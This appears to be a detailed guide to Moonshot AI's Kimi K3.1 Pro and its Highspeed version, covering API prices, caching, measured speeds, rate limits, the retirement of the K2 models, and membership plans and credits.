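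Developers switch to Highspeed by changing the model name in a request, so a program can use Highspeed while someone is waiting and the standard version for everything else. It is best not to switch in the middle of a long conversation, because the two versions probably keep separate caches. If they do, switching with 156,000 tokens of history would cost 62 cents to write a new cache, instead of 3 cents to read the existing one.

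### Cached input, cache writes and batches

Only the price of cached input didn't double. On launch day ModelIndex listed it at $0.20 per MTok for both versions, so the cache discount is 95% on Highspeed and 90% on the standard version. Moonshot also charged the same $0.15 for cached input on the fast and ordinary versions of its older K2 model, according to its *Product Pricing*.

The $0.20 price for cached input may have changed since launch, though nothing suggests that it has. In late November the price-comparison site CloudPrice still listed Highspeed at $4.00 and $20.00, but its list of versions doesn't include cached input prices. The current price is worth checking before a long job.

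Moonshot AI names K3.1 Pro and K3 as the models that support cache writes and doesn't mention Highspeed, so it's unclear whether Highspeed supports them. With the default five-minute TTL this makes little difference, because new input should cost $4.00 per MTok whether or not Moonshot AI bills it as a write. If Highspeed has a one-hour option at the usual double rate, a one-hour write would cost $8.00 per MTok.

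Moonshot AI doesn't list Highspeed for batch inference, but a customer who can wait 12 hours for results has little use for faster output. A million output tokens cost $6 with batch inference, $10 on the standard version and $20 on Highspeed.

### The coding session on Highspeed

A long job costs less than twice as much on Highspeed because cached input costs the same in both versions. The 30-call coding session, in which the agent resends a growing history with each call, costs about 1.5 times as much.

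| | Tokens | Standard | Highspeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| New input | 216,000 | $0.43 | $0.86 |
| Cached input | 4,524,000 | $0.90 | $0.90 |
| Output | 45,000 | $0.45 | $0.90 |
| Total | 4,785,000 | $1.79 | $2.67 |

The difference narrows as the session goes on. The first call has no cached input, so it costs twice as much on Highspeed, at 43 cents instead of 21.5. By the 30th call, most of the input comes from the cache, and the call costs 8.8 cents on Highspeed instead of 6.5.

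Without cache hits, the session would cost $19.86 on Highspeed instead of $9.93, so it makes sense to get caching working before paying for speed.

### Measured speeds

At launch, Artificial Analysis measured the standard version at 77 tokens per second, below the average of 81 for comparable models. Two to three times the standard version's speed would be about 154 to 231 tokens per second.

Artificial Analysis has since tested both versions on a newer edition of its Intelligence Index and reports the time each needs per task.

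| | Standard | Highspeed |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence Index score | 46 | 46 |
| Model time per task | 38.6 minutes | 16.3 minutes |
| Wait for the first answer token | 154 seconds | 71 seconds |
| Cost per task | $3.68 | $4.42 |

Highspeed was 2.4 times as fast on the tasks and 2.2 times as fast to begin an answer. Both figures are within Moonshot's range, though in the lower half. The equal scores also support the claim that the two versions have the same capabilities. (The standard version's earlier score of 55 came from a different set of tests.)

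The wait for the first answer token is long because it includes the model's reasoning. Time to first token, as usually measured, ends when the model generates its first token of any kind, including reasoning. Highspeed could shorten the wait for an answer by more than a minute without reducing the time to first token.

Highspeed cost surprisingly little extra, only 20% more per task. If both versions used the same number of each kind of token, cached input must have made up about 80% of the standard version's bill. That is possible, as many of the tests are long tasks that use tools. Highspeed may instead have had more cache hits or used fewer tokens, in which case some of the time saved may have come from shorter output.

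The Highspeed version costs more than the standard one but was no more reliable. About 5.5% of Artificial Analysis's requests to each version failed, while none of its requests to Moonshot's older models did.

### What an hour saved costs

At 77 tokens per second, the standard version takes about 390 seconds to generate 30,000 output tokens. Highspeed takes 195 seconds if it is twice as fast and 130 if it is three times as fast. The output costs $0.60 with Highspeed instead of $0.30, so the customer pays an extra $0.30 to save 195 to 260 seconds, or roughly $4 to $6 per hour saved.

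For an employer whose programmer costs $60 an hour, the Highspeed version is cheap if the programmer would otherwise sit waiting, but poor value if they would be doing something else.

Input raises the price of time, because the customer pays double for new input and may get nothing for it:

- In the coding session, Highspeed costs 88 cents more and saves about 5 to 6.5 minutes, or $8 to $11 per hour saved.
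- In the earlier request with 200,000 uncached tokens of company reports and 8,000 tokens of output, it costs 48 cents more and saves about a minute, or $25 to $33 per hour.
- On Artificial Analysis's tasks, it cost 74 cents more and saved 22 minutes, or about $2 per hour.

Highspeed is therefore best value for tasks with a lot of output and little new input, such as long reasoning on a short question, rather than summarising a large document for the first time.

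Lowering the reasoning effort can also make a job faster, and unlike Highspeed, it reduces the cost. In Artificial Analysis's tests, K3 at low effort took 16.8 minutes per task, almost the same as K3.1 Pro Highspeed, and cost $2.37. It started its answers after about 7 seconds instead of 71, but it scored 17, against Highspeed's 46. Low effort on the standard version is worth trying first for simple questions, while Highspeed makes more sense for hard problems.

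### When faster output doesn't help

Highspeed does not shorten the time an agent spends running tools. In the coding session, the standard version takes just under 10 minutes to generate 45,000 output tokens. If the agent also spends 20 seconds on tests after each call, that adds another 10 minutes. Highspeed would reduce the total from about 20 minutes to between 13 and 15, making the session only 1.3 to 1.5 times as fast. Projects with slower tests would benefit even less.

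Faster output also makes little difference when the agent has to wait for a person, for example when it stops to ask permission before changing a file and the programmer takes five minutes to notice.

The Highspeed version also doesn't help much with reading an answer on the screen. If the program displays the answer as the model generates it, the standard version already produces text much faster than people read. Its 77 tokens per second is at least 50 English words per second, and most people read about four. The reader will, however, notice the shorter period of reasoning before the answer starts.

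Large collections of independent jobs usually don't need Highspeed either. A company with 1,000 contracts to summarise can send many requests at once on the standard version, up to its account's limits, and finish sooner without paying double. Highspeed is more useful when each step depends on the last, because those steps can't run in parallel.

### How a provider can sell speed

Moonshot doesn't appear to have disclosed how it makes Highspeed faster. Providers have several ways to speed up a model without changing its answers, and the simplest is to have each processor serve fewer customers at once.

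To generate a token, a processor has to read the parameters it needs from memory. This often takes longer than the calculations for a single customer, so providers group many customers' requests and use each reading for all of them. Engineers call this group a batch, which is unrelated to batch inference. A smaller batch delivers each customer's tokens faster, but it produces fewer tokens in total and leaves fewer customers to share the cost of the processor.

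SemiAnalysis' *Running Kimi K3 on B300* measures this trade-off for coding-agent work on a recent Nvidia processor. It calculates costs assuming that the provider rents each processor for $2.26 an hour.

| Tokens per second for each user | Total tokens per second per processor | Cost per million total tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 7,855 | $0.08 |
| 75 | 4,650 | $0.14 |
| 100 | 4,051 | $0.15 |
| 150 | 2,075 | $0.30 |
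| 200 | 2,027 | $0.31 |

Going from 75 to 150 tokens per second roughly doubles the cost, and Moonshot's price also roughly doubles for a similar increase in speed. The costs are much lower than Moonshot's output prices partly because the total includes input tokens, most of them from the cache.

The trade-off is uneven, however. Going from 75 to 100 tokens per second costs very little, as does going from 150 to 200. SemiAnalysis tested 15 configurations of K3, all with the program vLLM. Moonshot's own servers may behave differently. The results make a doubled price plausible but can't show how much Moonshot profits from it.

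Speculative decoding is another way to gain speed. A language model normally generates one token at a time, and each requires a full pass through the model. With speculative decoding, a much smaller model quickly drafts the next few tokens, and the large model checks them all in one pass. If the draft contains seven tokens and the large model accepts only the first four, it supplies the fifth itself, so one pass produces five tokens instead of one.

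The check can make each possible output exactly as likely as it would have been from the large model alone. In the standard method, the software accepts a token with probability min(1, p/q), where p is the probability the large model gives it and q is the probability the small model gave it. After a rejection, the software draws a replacement from the tokens to which the small model gave less probability than the large model does. A provider using this method could truthfully advertise the same capabilities at a higher speed.

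vLLM's *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026) includes settings for a drafting model of this kind, which the company Inferact trained for K3 and released publicly. The settings tell it to draft seven tokens at a time. How much time this saves depends on how many the large model accepts, so predictable text such as routine code tends to gain the most. The gain also tends to shrink in large batches, where the processor has less spare capacity to spend on drafts it may reject. Speculative decoding and small batches therefore work well together.

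Better hardware also helps. SemiAnalysis' *Fastest GPU for Kimi K3* reports that, at 50 tokens per second for each user, Nvidia's GB300 NVL72 system produces 32% more tokens per processor than the B300 and about five times as many as AMD's MI355X. A provider can use the extra capacity to serve more customers or serve each one faster. The hosting company Baseten ran Kimi K2.5 at over 340 tokens per second by combining newer Nvidia processors with speculative decoding, according to Plushcap's *How we built the fastest Kimi K2.5 on Artificial Analysis*.

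### K2.7 Code Highspeed and earlier fast versions

Moonshot AI has sold faster versions of its models since at least August 2025, when it introduced kimi-k2-turbo-preview. Willison (2025) quotes the company's announcement that this was the same model running at 40 tokens per second, up from 10. Later that year, the company told developers that coding was a primary use of its API and was "extremely speed-sensitive".

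The closest precedent for the new version is Kimi K2.7 Code Highspeed, a faster edition of Moonshot's earlier coding model. Moonshot AI's *编程模型 Kimi K2.7 Code 定价* gives its speed as about 180 tokens per second, or up to 260 when the context is short. It also cost twice as much as the standard version, but there the doubling included cached input:

| Price per MTok in China | K2.7 Code | K2.7 Code Highspeed |
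|---|---|---|
| Uncached input | ¥6.50 | ¥13.00 |
| Cached input | ¥1.30 | ¥2.60 |
| Output | ¥27.00 | ¥54.00 |

A job on K2.7 Code Highspeed therefore cost twice as much as on the standard version, no matter how much of its input was cached. The reseller CometAPI calculates that a task with 200,000 input tokens and 20,000 output tokens cost $0.54 on Highspeed and $0.27 on standard without caching, and $0.24 and $0.12 with all the input cached. On K3.1 Pro, the same task with all the input cached costs $0.44 on Highspeed and $0.24 on standard, a ratio of 1.8.

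The Highspeed versions of K3.1 Pro and K2.7 Code should produce output at broadly similar rates, and each costs twice as much as its standard version. K3.1 Pro gets a smaller speedup, two to three times, mostly because its standard version is already faster. Alibaba Cloud, which resells K2.7 Code Highspeed from Moonshot's servers, advertises it as five to six times faster than the standard version. If that speedup brought it to 180 tokens per second, standard K2.7 Code ran at only about 30 to 36, less than half the speed of standard K3.1 Pro.

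Customers pay far more per hour saved with K3.1 Pro Highspeed than they did with K2.7 Code Highspeed. The older model's Highspeed output cost about $8 per million tokens, $4 more than the standard version's, and each million tokens arrived six to eight hours sooner. That is about 50 to 65 cents per hour saved, compared with $4 to $6 on K3.1 Pro. Many programmers who found K2.7 Code too slow had good reason to pay for Highspeed, but the standard K3.1 Pro may already be fast enough.

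## Using the Kimi API: accounts, limits and the end of the K2 models

To call Kimi K3.1 Pro, a developer needs an account on Moonshot's API platform, an API key and a top-up of at least $1. Moonshot AI unlocks the model after the first successful payment. The $1 is prepaid credit and buys 500,000 tokens of uncached input or 100,000 tokens of output. When an account's total top-ups reach $5, Moonshot AI adds a $5 voucher.

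Moonshot AI's help page lists only WeChat Pay and Alipay as payment methods for individual customers. Much of the page seems to describe the Chinese platform, so customers elsewhere may find other options at checkout.

Moonshot AI's Chinese and international platforms have separate accounts, balances and keys. Using a key from one platform on the other produces a 401 error (failed authentication), as does using a Kimi Code key on either. On the Chinese platform, the minimum top-up is ¥10, and new users get a ¥15 voucher once they verify their identity.

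The developer creates the key in the platform's console. Moonshot AI recommends storing it in an environment variable, a setting outside the program's code, because anyone with the key can spend the account's balance. The program needs the address of Moonshot's servers, the key, a message and the exact model name, either kimi-k3.1-pro or kimi-k3.1-pro-highspeed.

A common mistake is to use OpenAI's software library without changing the server address. The request then goes to OpenAI, which has no Kimi models and returns a "model not found" error.

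### Three request formats

The Kimi API accepts requests in three formats: OpenAI's Chat Completions, OpenAI's newer Responses, and Anthropic's Messages. Much existing software uses Chat Completions.

In September, Moonshot AI's *Use Kimi API in Codex and Claude Code* (2026) announced that programmers could connect OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code, two coding agents, directly to Kimi models. Codex uses the Responses format and Claude Code uses Messages. Responses doesn't accept video, so a developer who needs video input has to extract still frames or use Chat Completions.

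Claude Code uses different models for the main conversation, background summaries and sub-agents (helpers that each handle part of a task), so Moonshot AI tells users to enter a Kimi model name for each role when setting it up. If they leave one out, Claude Code requests a model that Moonshot's servers don't recognise, and that part of the program can fail without a visible error.

The model name is also different for Claude Code, where Moonshot tells users to enter kimi-k3[1m], which it calls a compatible alias, instead of kimi-k3.1-pro. It isn't clear whether the alias runs K3 or K3.1 Pro, and K3's prices are 50% higher. Moonshot lists kimi-k3.1-pro among the names that the Messages format accepts, so that name may be worth trying in Claude Code too. With either name, it makes sense to check the billing details after the first session.

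### Where compatibility ends

Moonshot AI says developers can migrate from OpenAI or Anthropic by changing only the server address and API key, but this isn't enough for programs that adjust the sampling settings, which control how the model chooses each token.

A language model gives every possible next token a score, and the software converts the scores into probabilities. The probability of a token with score z is proportional to exp(z/T), where T is a setting called temperature. At a temperature of 1, two tokens might have probabilities of 60% and 40%. At 0.5, these would become about 69% and 31%, and near zero the software would almost always choose the more likely token. Developers often set a low temperature when they want consistent answers, such as when extracting amounts from invoices.

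Developers can't change the temperature of K3.1 Pro, which Moonshot AI fixes at 1.0 for its K3 models. It also fixes top_p at 0.95, which limits the choice of each token to the smallest group of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least 95%. It fixes n at 1, so each request produces one reply, and sets both repetition penalties to zero. The same rules apply to Highspeed, and any other value returns an error. A developer can still require replies to follow a strict layout, such as a date and an amount in named fields, but the contents may vary from one attempt to the next.

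The requirement to send back the model's complete previous message, including its reasoning, also applies when the model uses tools. Suppose a user asks about the weather in Beijing. The model's first message contains its reasoning and a request to run a weather tool, with an identifier. The program runs the tool and sends back that entire message, followed by the result labelled with the same identifier. Many chat programs save only the visible answer and need to be changed. According to Nvidia's page on Kimi K3, the reason for the requirement is that K3 was trained on conversations that kept the earlier reasoning. The model's answers may be worse without that reasoning, because it wasn't trained on conversations that leave it out.

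It is best to choose the reasoning effort before a conversation starts. Moonshot AI warns that changing it partway through prevents cache hits on the earlier text, so the customer pays the full input price for that text again.

The field that limits output, formerly max_tokens, is now called max_completion_tokens, except in the Messages format, which still requires max_tokens. If a program doesn't set the new field, replies are limited to 131,072 tokens, and the output of a reply that long would cost about $1.31.

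### Account tiers and rate limits

Moonshot limits how fast each account can use the API, and the limits rise with the total amount the customer has ever paid in. Moonshot AI's *Recharge and Rate Limiting* gave these tiers in July 2026:

| Tier | Total top-ups | Requests at once | Requests per minute | Tokens per minute | Tokens per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1 | 1 | 3 | 500,000 | 1,500,000 |
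| 1 | $10 | 50 | 200 | 2,000,000 | Unlimited |
| 2 | $20 | 100 | 500 | 3,000,000 | Unlimited |
| 3 | $100 | 200 | 5,000 | 3,000,000 | Unlimited |
| 4 | $1,000 | 400 | 5,000 | 4,000,000 | Unlimited |
| 5 | $3,000 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 5,000,000 | Unlimited |

The figures may have changed since then. Moonshot AI said it planned to update the rules in August because a surge of abnormal requests was making its servers unstable. The console shows an account's current limits. In China, Moonshot AI's *充值与限速* listed the same limits in May, with Tier 1 starting at ¥50 and Tier 5 at ¥20,000.

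The limits loosen most between Tier 0 and Tier 1. A customer who has paid in $10 reaches Tier 1 and can run 50 requests at once instead of one, with no daily limit. The $5 voucher doesn't count towards the $10, so someone who has paid in $5 still needs to add another $5.

The 30-call coding session described earlier would exceed Tier 0's daily limit of 1.5 million tokens on its 13th call. This assumes that cached tokens count in full towards the limit, and Moonshot doesn't appear to exempt them. The first 12 calls send 1.46 million input tokens but cost only about 73 cents, because most of the input comes from the cache.

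The agent could stop even sooner because of how Moonshot counts output. According to Moonshot AI's *Rate limits*, each request counts toward the limit as its input plus its max_completion_tokens value, regardless of how much the model generates. Customers pay only for the tokens actually used. If the default value of 131,072 also counts, the coding agent would get through six calls at Tier 0.

The same rule can slow down a larger account. At Tier 1, a program that keeps the default maximum output could send only about 15 short requests a minute before reaching 2 million tokens, even though the table lists a limit of 200. If the developer lowers the maximum output to 8,000 tokens, the program can send all 200, as long as the input averages no more than 2,000 tokens.

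Moonshot shares rate limits across all its models, so Highspeed doesn't seem to have limits of its own. Moving some requests to Highspeed therefore doesn't let a program send more tokens per minute. Highspeed can help an account that keeps reaching its limit on simultaneous requests, because each request finishes sooner. Creating more API keys doesn't help, since the limits apply to the whole account. Customers who need more than their tier allows can apply through a form. Web searches have a separate limit.

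### Errors and overspending

When an account exceeds a limit, the server rejects the request with error 429. The same error appears when the balance has run out or Moonshot's servers are overloaded. A top-up won't help if the servers are overloaded, so developers should check the error type before paying for a higher tier. Moonshot doesn't charge for requests that end in this error.

Automatic retries can make the problem worse. OpenAI's library retries a failed request twice by default, and all three attempts count towards the limit, so one failing request can use up a whole minute's allowance at Tier 0. If a program times out and retries, the original request may still be running on Moonshot's servers, and the customer could pay for both.

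Customers can set a daily budget for each project. The platform rejects further requests once the budget is spent, but this cutoff may take about ten minutes to take effect. In that time, a faulty program on a Tier 1 account that sends 2 million uncached input tokens a minute would add another $40 to the bill.

Moonshot may also lower the limits temporarily when its servers are full. If it considers an account's activity abnormal, it restricts the account and says the restriction can't be lifted. A business that depends on the API would be wise to avoid sending sudden bursts of test requests from its main account.

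### The end of the K2 models

Moonshot AI closed its older K2 series to newly registered users on 31 October 2026 and plans to retire it by the end of December. Existing users can keep using it until then. The series now consists of K2.6, a general-purpose model, and the two versions of K2.7 Code.

Moonshot AI already retired its original K2 models on 25 May this year, followed by K2.5 and the older moonshot-v1 series on 31 August, according to its *Model List*. Since the August retirement, requests for those models have returned a "model not found" error, according to the company's changelog. A program that still requests K2.6 in January will therefore probably stop working rather than switch to K3.1 Pro automatically.

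Moving from a K2 model to K3.1 Pro takes small code changes. Moonshot AI's *模型参数参考* covers the move to K3, and K3.1 Pro follows the same rules. A developer using K2.6 needs to change the model name, remove the thinking field and have the program send back complete messages. K2.7 Code already requires complete messages, so changing the name is usually enough.

Some customers may be able to keep using K2.7 Code through another host, because Moonshot's retirement date applies only to its own service. Cloudflare's *Moonshot AI Kimi K2.7 Code now available on Workers AI* (2026) announced in June that Cloudflare was offering the model. GitHub (2026), however, scheduled K2.7 Code for removal from its Copilot coding assistant on 2 October and suggested K3 as the alternative.

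### What the move does to a bill

K3.1 Pro is considerably more expensive than K2.6, whose prices appear in *Kimi K2 API Rate Limits, Pricing & Performance (July 2026)* (2026).

| Price per MTok | K2.6 | K3.1 Pro | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncached input | $0.95 | $2.00 | 111% |
| Cached input | $0.16 | $0.20 | 25% |
| Output | $4.00 | $10.00 | 150% |

Standard K2.7 Code also costs $0.95 for input and $4.00 for output, half the Highspeed prices in LLM Reference's *Using Kimi K2.7-Code HighSpeed on Moonshot AI Kimi*. Cached input would cost about $0.19 if the discount is the same as in China.

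At equal token counts, the increase depends mostly on how much of the input comes from the cache:

| Job | K2.6 | K3.1 Pro | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500-token question, 8,000 tokens of output | $0.032 | $0.081 | 2.5 |
| 200,000 uncached tokens of reports, 8,000 of output | $0.22 | $0.48 | 2.2 |
| 30-call coding session | $1.11 | $1.79 | 1.6 |

A company that spends $1,000 a month on jobs like these with K2.6 would pay about $1,600 to $2,500 for the same number of tokens on K3.1 Pro. The coding session costs about $1.24 on K2.7 Code and around 1.4 times as much on K3.1 Pro.

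Costs could rise much more for simple jobs, because K2.6 can answer without reasoning and K3.1 Pro can't. Suppose a company sorts a thousand emails of 500 tokens each, and each answer takes 50 tokens. The job costs about 68 cents on K2.6 with reasoning turned off. If K3.1 Pro generates 500 tokens of reasoning for each email, the job costs $6.50.

### What could offset the rise

Batch inference would cut the cost of the email job to $3.90, which is still almost six times the K2.6 price. Even with the batch discount, K3.1 Pro costs 26% more than K2.6 for uncached input and 50% more for output.

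Lowering the reasoning effort helps most when output makes up nearly the whole bill. For the 500-token question, K3.1 Pro would match K2.6's cost if it generated about 3,100 tokens instead of 8,000. For the company reports, K3.1 Pro would cost more than K2.6 however little it reasoned, because its input alone costs $0.40 and the entire request on K2.6 costs $0.22.

K3.1 Pro may also need fewer attempts, so a coding job that succeeds the first time can cost less than one that takes two or three tries on K2.7 Code. Its larger context window also lets developers avoid splitting up long documents. Whether this saves money depends on the work. If K2.6 already sorts emails correctly, for example, switching to a more capable model brings little benefit.

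Customers of K2.7 Code Highspeed are in a better position, because they were already paying double. The coding session costs about $2.49 on that model, assuming the usual discount on cached input. It costs $1.79 on the slower, standard K3.1 Pro and $2.67 on K3.1 Pro Highspeed.

Moonshot doesn't appear to have released a cheaper replacement for the K2 models. Its help page recommends K3.1 Pro to customers who want to control costs, and the other remaining model, K3, is more expensive. Huxiu reports that a Flash version is in development, so a cheaper model may be coming, but Moonshot doesn't seem to have announced a price or release date. Customers who need to leave K2 by the end of December can't count on it arriving in time.

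## Kimi and Kimi Work: what a membership includes

Users of the Kimi assistant can type a question or upload a file. The model can search the web, open a page, run Python code to analyse data and, if the user has turned memory on, refer to past chats. Kimi's beginner's guide lists these tools as built in, so members, unlike API customers, don't have to set them up.

Moonshot has merged ordinary chat and agent tasks, so a user can ask for a fact and then, in the same box, for a slide deck or a financial model. K3 can deliver these as editable PowerPoint or Excel files. The menu has shortcuts for common jobs, such as Deep Research for long reports and Build for websites.

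When a chat gets too long, the system may compress its earliest parts, and the model can lose track of instructions given at the start. The guide recommends a new chat for each task.

### Kimi Work

Kimi Work, Moonshot's agent for office tasks, is the "Work" mode of Kimi's desktop program, which also has a "Chat" mode. The program runs on Macs with an Apple chip and macOS 12 or later, and on PCs with Windows 10 or later.

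According to Kimi's product overview, Kimi Work handles everyday jobs such as organising files, analysing data and producing reports. For example, a user might ask it to total a folder of invoices, check the totals against a supplier's website and put them in a spreadsheet. Kimi Work divides the job into steps, reads the files, operates the browser and creates the spreadsheet. It can also connect to services such as Notion and Canva and to professional databases in finance and law. For large jobs, a mode called Agent Swarm can divide the work among up to 300 sub-agents.

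Users choose whether Kimi Work must ask permission before it acts. Asking is slower but safer, especially with files that have no backup. Users can also schedule repeated jobs, such as a briefing every morning, though the computer presumably has to be on at the time.

The model runs on Moonshot's servers because it is far too large for an ordinary computer. The contents of any file it reads therefore leave the user's computer, even though Moonshot calls Kimi Work a local agent. Moonshot released Kimi Work in beta on 3 June 2026 and in July was still testing basic functions such as browser operation and file handling.

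### Choosing K3.1 Pro or Highspeed

In Kimi, users choose a model from a menu above the input box and then set how much it should reason. K3.1 Pro and Highspeed presumably appear in this menu, but in mid-November Moonshot's instructions, *How to choose*, still listed only K2.6, K3 and K3 Cluster, which uses many sub-agents for large jobs.

The instructions for Kimi Work explain how to switch between a single agent and Agent Swarm, but not how to choose K3.1 Pro or Highspeed. Moonshot also doesn't appear to have said how much faster Highspeed uses up a member's credits. Highspeed costs up to twice as much on the API, so it makes sense to run one task on it and check the credit balance before using it all day. Kimi Code has its own rules on which plans include Highspeed.

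### Plans and prices

The international plans are Plus, Pro, Max and Ultra. This table combines Moonshot AI's price list of 19 October with the benefits listed in Kimi's *Kimi K3 Pricing Explained* (2026), which also covers free accounts.

| | Free | Plus | Pro | Max | Ultra |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price with monthly billing | $0 | $19 | $39 | $99 | $199 |
| Price for a year paid at once | $0 | $180 | $372 | $948 | $1,908 |
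| Agent credits | Basic | More | 2× | 5× | 10× |
| Agent tasks at once | 1 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| Scheduled tasks | 2 | 10 | 15 | 20 | 25 |
| Projects | 2 | 20 | 20 | 100 | 100 |
| Project storage | 500 MB | 20 GB | 20 GB | 50 GB | 50 GB |
| Agent Swarm | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Kimi Claw | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Chats of up to 1M tokens | No | No | No | Yes | Yes |

Paying annually saves about 20%. Kimi Claw is a personal assistant that runs on its own cloud computer. All paid plans also include a priority queue for agent tasks, which Moonshot advertises as "4× speed". This queue is separate from the Highspeed model.

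Free users can try agent tasks, but only one at a time and with a small allowance. Kimi's home page invites visitors to try K3.1 Pro, though it's unclear how much they can use it without paying.

The larger plans seem to offer no bulk discount. If the credit multiples are relative to Plus, as they appear to be, credits that cost $19 on Plus cost $19.50 on Pro, $19.80 on Max and $19.90 on Ultra. A larger plan is useful for getting more credits in one account, or features that the smaller plans lack.

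Only Max and Ultra members can use the model's full million-token context in a chat. A Pro member who needed it for a single document would have to pay $60 more for the month. That much input costs about $2 on the API, so someone comfortable with developer tools could save money there.

### The older musical names

Moonshot previously named its plans after musical tempos. Adagio was free, Moderato cost $19 a month, Allegretto $39, Allegro $99 and Vivace $199. The change to the current names confused some customers. On 20 July, Moonshot apologised in Kimi's *Notice on Membership Subscription Plan Adjustments* (2026) and assured existing subscribers that they would keep their benefits.

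Those subscribers can continue to renew their old plans under the old names and rules. Switching may not be a good deal. In the spring, Kimi's *membership overview* estimated that a month's credits covered about 60 agent tasks on Moderato, 150 on Allegretto, 360 on Allegro and 720 on Vivace. Allegretto therefore had 2.5 times as many credits as Moderato, whereas Pro has only twice as many as Plus. If Plus and Moderato have equal credits, an Allegretto subscriber who switches to Pro would lose a fifth of their credits at the same monthly price, and Allegro and Vivace subscribers would lose a sixth.

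This is only an estimate, because Moonshot doesn't seem to have published the amounts. Switching does have a clear advantage for programmers, because the new plans have no weekly limit on Kimi Code.

### The Chinese plans

In China, Kimi has a fifth paid plan, Go, for people who want documents, presentations and research but not Kimi Code. Kimi's *Membership Pricing and Plan Overview* gives the monthly prices, and Moonshot AI lists the credit multiples.

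| Plan in China | Monthly billing | Credits relative to Go |
|---|---|---|
| Go | ¥49 | 1× |
| Plus | ¥99 | 2× |
| Pro | ¥199 | 4× |
| Max | ¥699 | 14× |
| Ultra | ¥1,399 | 28× |

Plans with the same name differ between the Chinese and international markets. Max has 7 times the credits of Plus in China and 5 times internationally, while Ultra has 14 times in China and 10 times internationally. The Chinese Plus and Pro plans cost less than the international ones, at about $15 and $30, and the Chinese Max and Ultra plans cost slightly more, at about $105 and $210. These conversions use the exchange rate implied by Moonshot's API prices for K3, ¥20 to $3.

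The legacy plan names also differ between China and the international service. China's legacy plans run from Andante to Allegro, with no Vivace, so advice about Allegro on a Chinese forum may not apply to an international subscriber.

### How Moonshot counts credits

Until this spring, each feature had its own quota, such as 20 agent tasks and 20 slide decks a month, and a simple task counted the same as a complicated one. The shared credits replaced those quotas, and now even a quick question to the older K2.6 model uses credits.

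According to Kimi's *Credit update & usage rules*, the credits a task uses depend on the number of tokens, the model, the length of the context, the tools and the plan. Moonshot shows the balance as a percentage and doesn't appear to publish a rate per token, so members can't calculate in advance how much of their balance a task will use, while API customers can roughly calculate what a task will cost. Members have to learn from experience, helped by a usage record that lists each task's share of the monthly credits.

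In the Kimi announcement that introduced the shared pool, Moonshot estimated that someone who made only slide decks could make 40 to 50 a month, which works out to about 2% to 2.5% of the credits per deck. In *单Token降价撞上Agent高消耗* (2026), 李丹 cites a K3.1 Pro user who spent 1.07% of the monthly credits in an hour of normal use. At that rate, the credits would last about 93 hours.

Credits refresh each month on the day of the month the subscription began, even for members who pay yearly. A member therefore can't save up a year's allowance for one large project. If a task fails because of a system error, the member can report it with the thumbs-down button and ask for the credits back.

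Some features use credits even when nobody is working. A Kimi Claw cloud computer uses about 0.6% of the credits each day, or 18% over 30 days. Members who no longer need it can save their files and delete it to stop this. A website published through Kimi uses another 0.08%, apparently also each day, until the owner unpublishes it.

### 3D Make

Moonshot launched 3D Make alongside K3.1 Pro. Users describe an object or scene, and the model creates it. According to Huxiu, they can view and edit the result online and export it for 3D printing. The feature can also make 3D web pages and has a Remix option.

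3D Make doesn't seem to have a separate price or allowance, so it presumably uses the shared credits. How many it will use is hard to predict. Huxiu describes a Reddit user who asked for a basic 3D game demo and ran out of quota in about ten minutes, before getting a result. The user had hit a five-hour limit, which applies only to Kimi Code, so the job probably didn't run in 3D Make. Still, it suggests that 3D work can use a lot of tokens, so a simple object is a safer first test than a whole game.

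### The quota problems after launch

Some of the heavy usage was Moonshot's fault. On 26 October the company apologised to members for throttling K3.1 Pro and for "unnecessary" credit use, in a statement reprinted in 扬子晚报's *会员使用K3.1 Pro时出现限流及不必要的额度消耗* (2026). It said it was reducing needless calls to sub-agents and shortening the model's output. A single request could therefore have used a member's credits on several agents.

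Moonshot gave every paying member back 25% of a month's credits, about a week's worth. A member who had used 60% of the month's credits went down to 35%, and one who had used 10% went to zero. Members received no cash. Radar Digital's *Kimi refunds 25% of quota after failures in K3.1 Pro* (2026) notes that Moonshot gave no figures for how much less the model would use after the changes. The hour of use that 李丹 cites dates from before or around the fix, so the credits may now last longer.

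The two previous launches also caused trouble. *Kimi突然道歉，给出大额补偿* (刘峰, 2026) reports that Moonshot deducted too many credits from some members after releasing K2.6 in April, and restored everyone's full monthly allowance. In July, Moonshot stopped accepting new subscribers two days after K3 came out because it was running out of computing capacity. Given this record, it is sensible to pay for a single month before committing to a year, especially just after a launch.

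### Business plans

Kimi Business is a yearly subscription for teams. In China it costs ¥4,200 per seat, with a minimum of two seats, and includes Kimi Work, Kimi Code and chats of up to a million tokens. The cheapest personal plan with chats that long, Max, costs ¥6,708 a year. For a team that mainly needs long context, Kimi Business is 37% cheaper per seat, though it may include fewer credits.

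The latest available international price is from June, when Kimi's business page listed seats at $599 a year with a five-seat minimum, for a total of at least $2,995. Each seat covered about 150 agent tasks a month, the same as Allegretto, which cost $468 a year when billed monthly. These terms may have changed since.

Business members pay more partly for privacy. Moonshot doesn't train its models on business customers' data by default, and Kimi's FAQ presents this as a main difference from personal plans. Companies whose employees use personal memberships may not have the same protection. Business members also get a separate workspace for company chats, but they can't use it in the mobile app.

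The company can add seats at any time for a proportional price, and each new member gets a full month's credits immediately. Removing someone ends their access at once, but the company can't reassign the seat until the next billing cycle.

Kimi Business administrators do not appear to need to switch K3.1 Pro on for their members. Kimi's description of the administrator's role includes buying seats, inviting and managing members and viewing orders, but not enabling models. TrustList reports that company administrators must switch K3.1 Pro on because it is off by default, but it gives no source.

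The claim may come from a GitHub Copilot rule. When GitHub (2026) added K3 in August, it kept the model off for business and enterprise customers until an administrator enabled it. GitHub's *About default availability of Copilot models* applies the same rule to other open-weight models. It lists K3 and K2.7 Code but not K3.1 Pro, which would presumably also be off by default if GitHub added it.

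## Kimi Code: models, quotas and limits

Kimi Code is Moonshot's coding agent. A programmer describes a bug or a new feature, and the agent reads the project's files, edits them, runs commands and checks the results. Moonshot offers it as a desktop program for Mac, Windows and Linux, as a command-line tool and as an extension for the code editor VS Code. Some other editors, such as Zed, can connect to the command-line tool.

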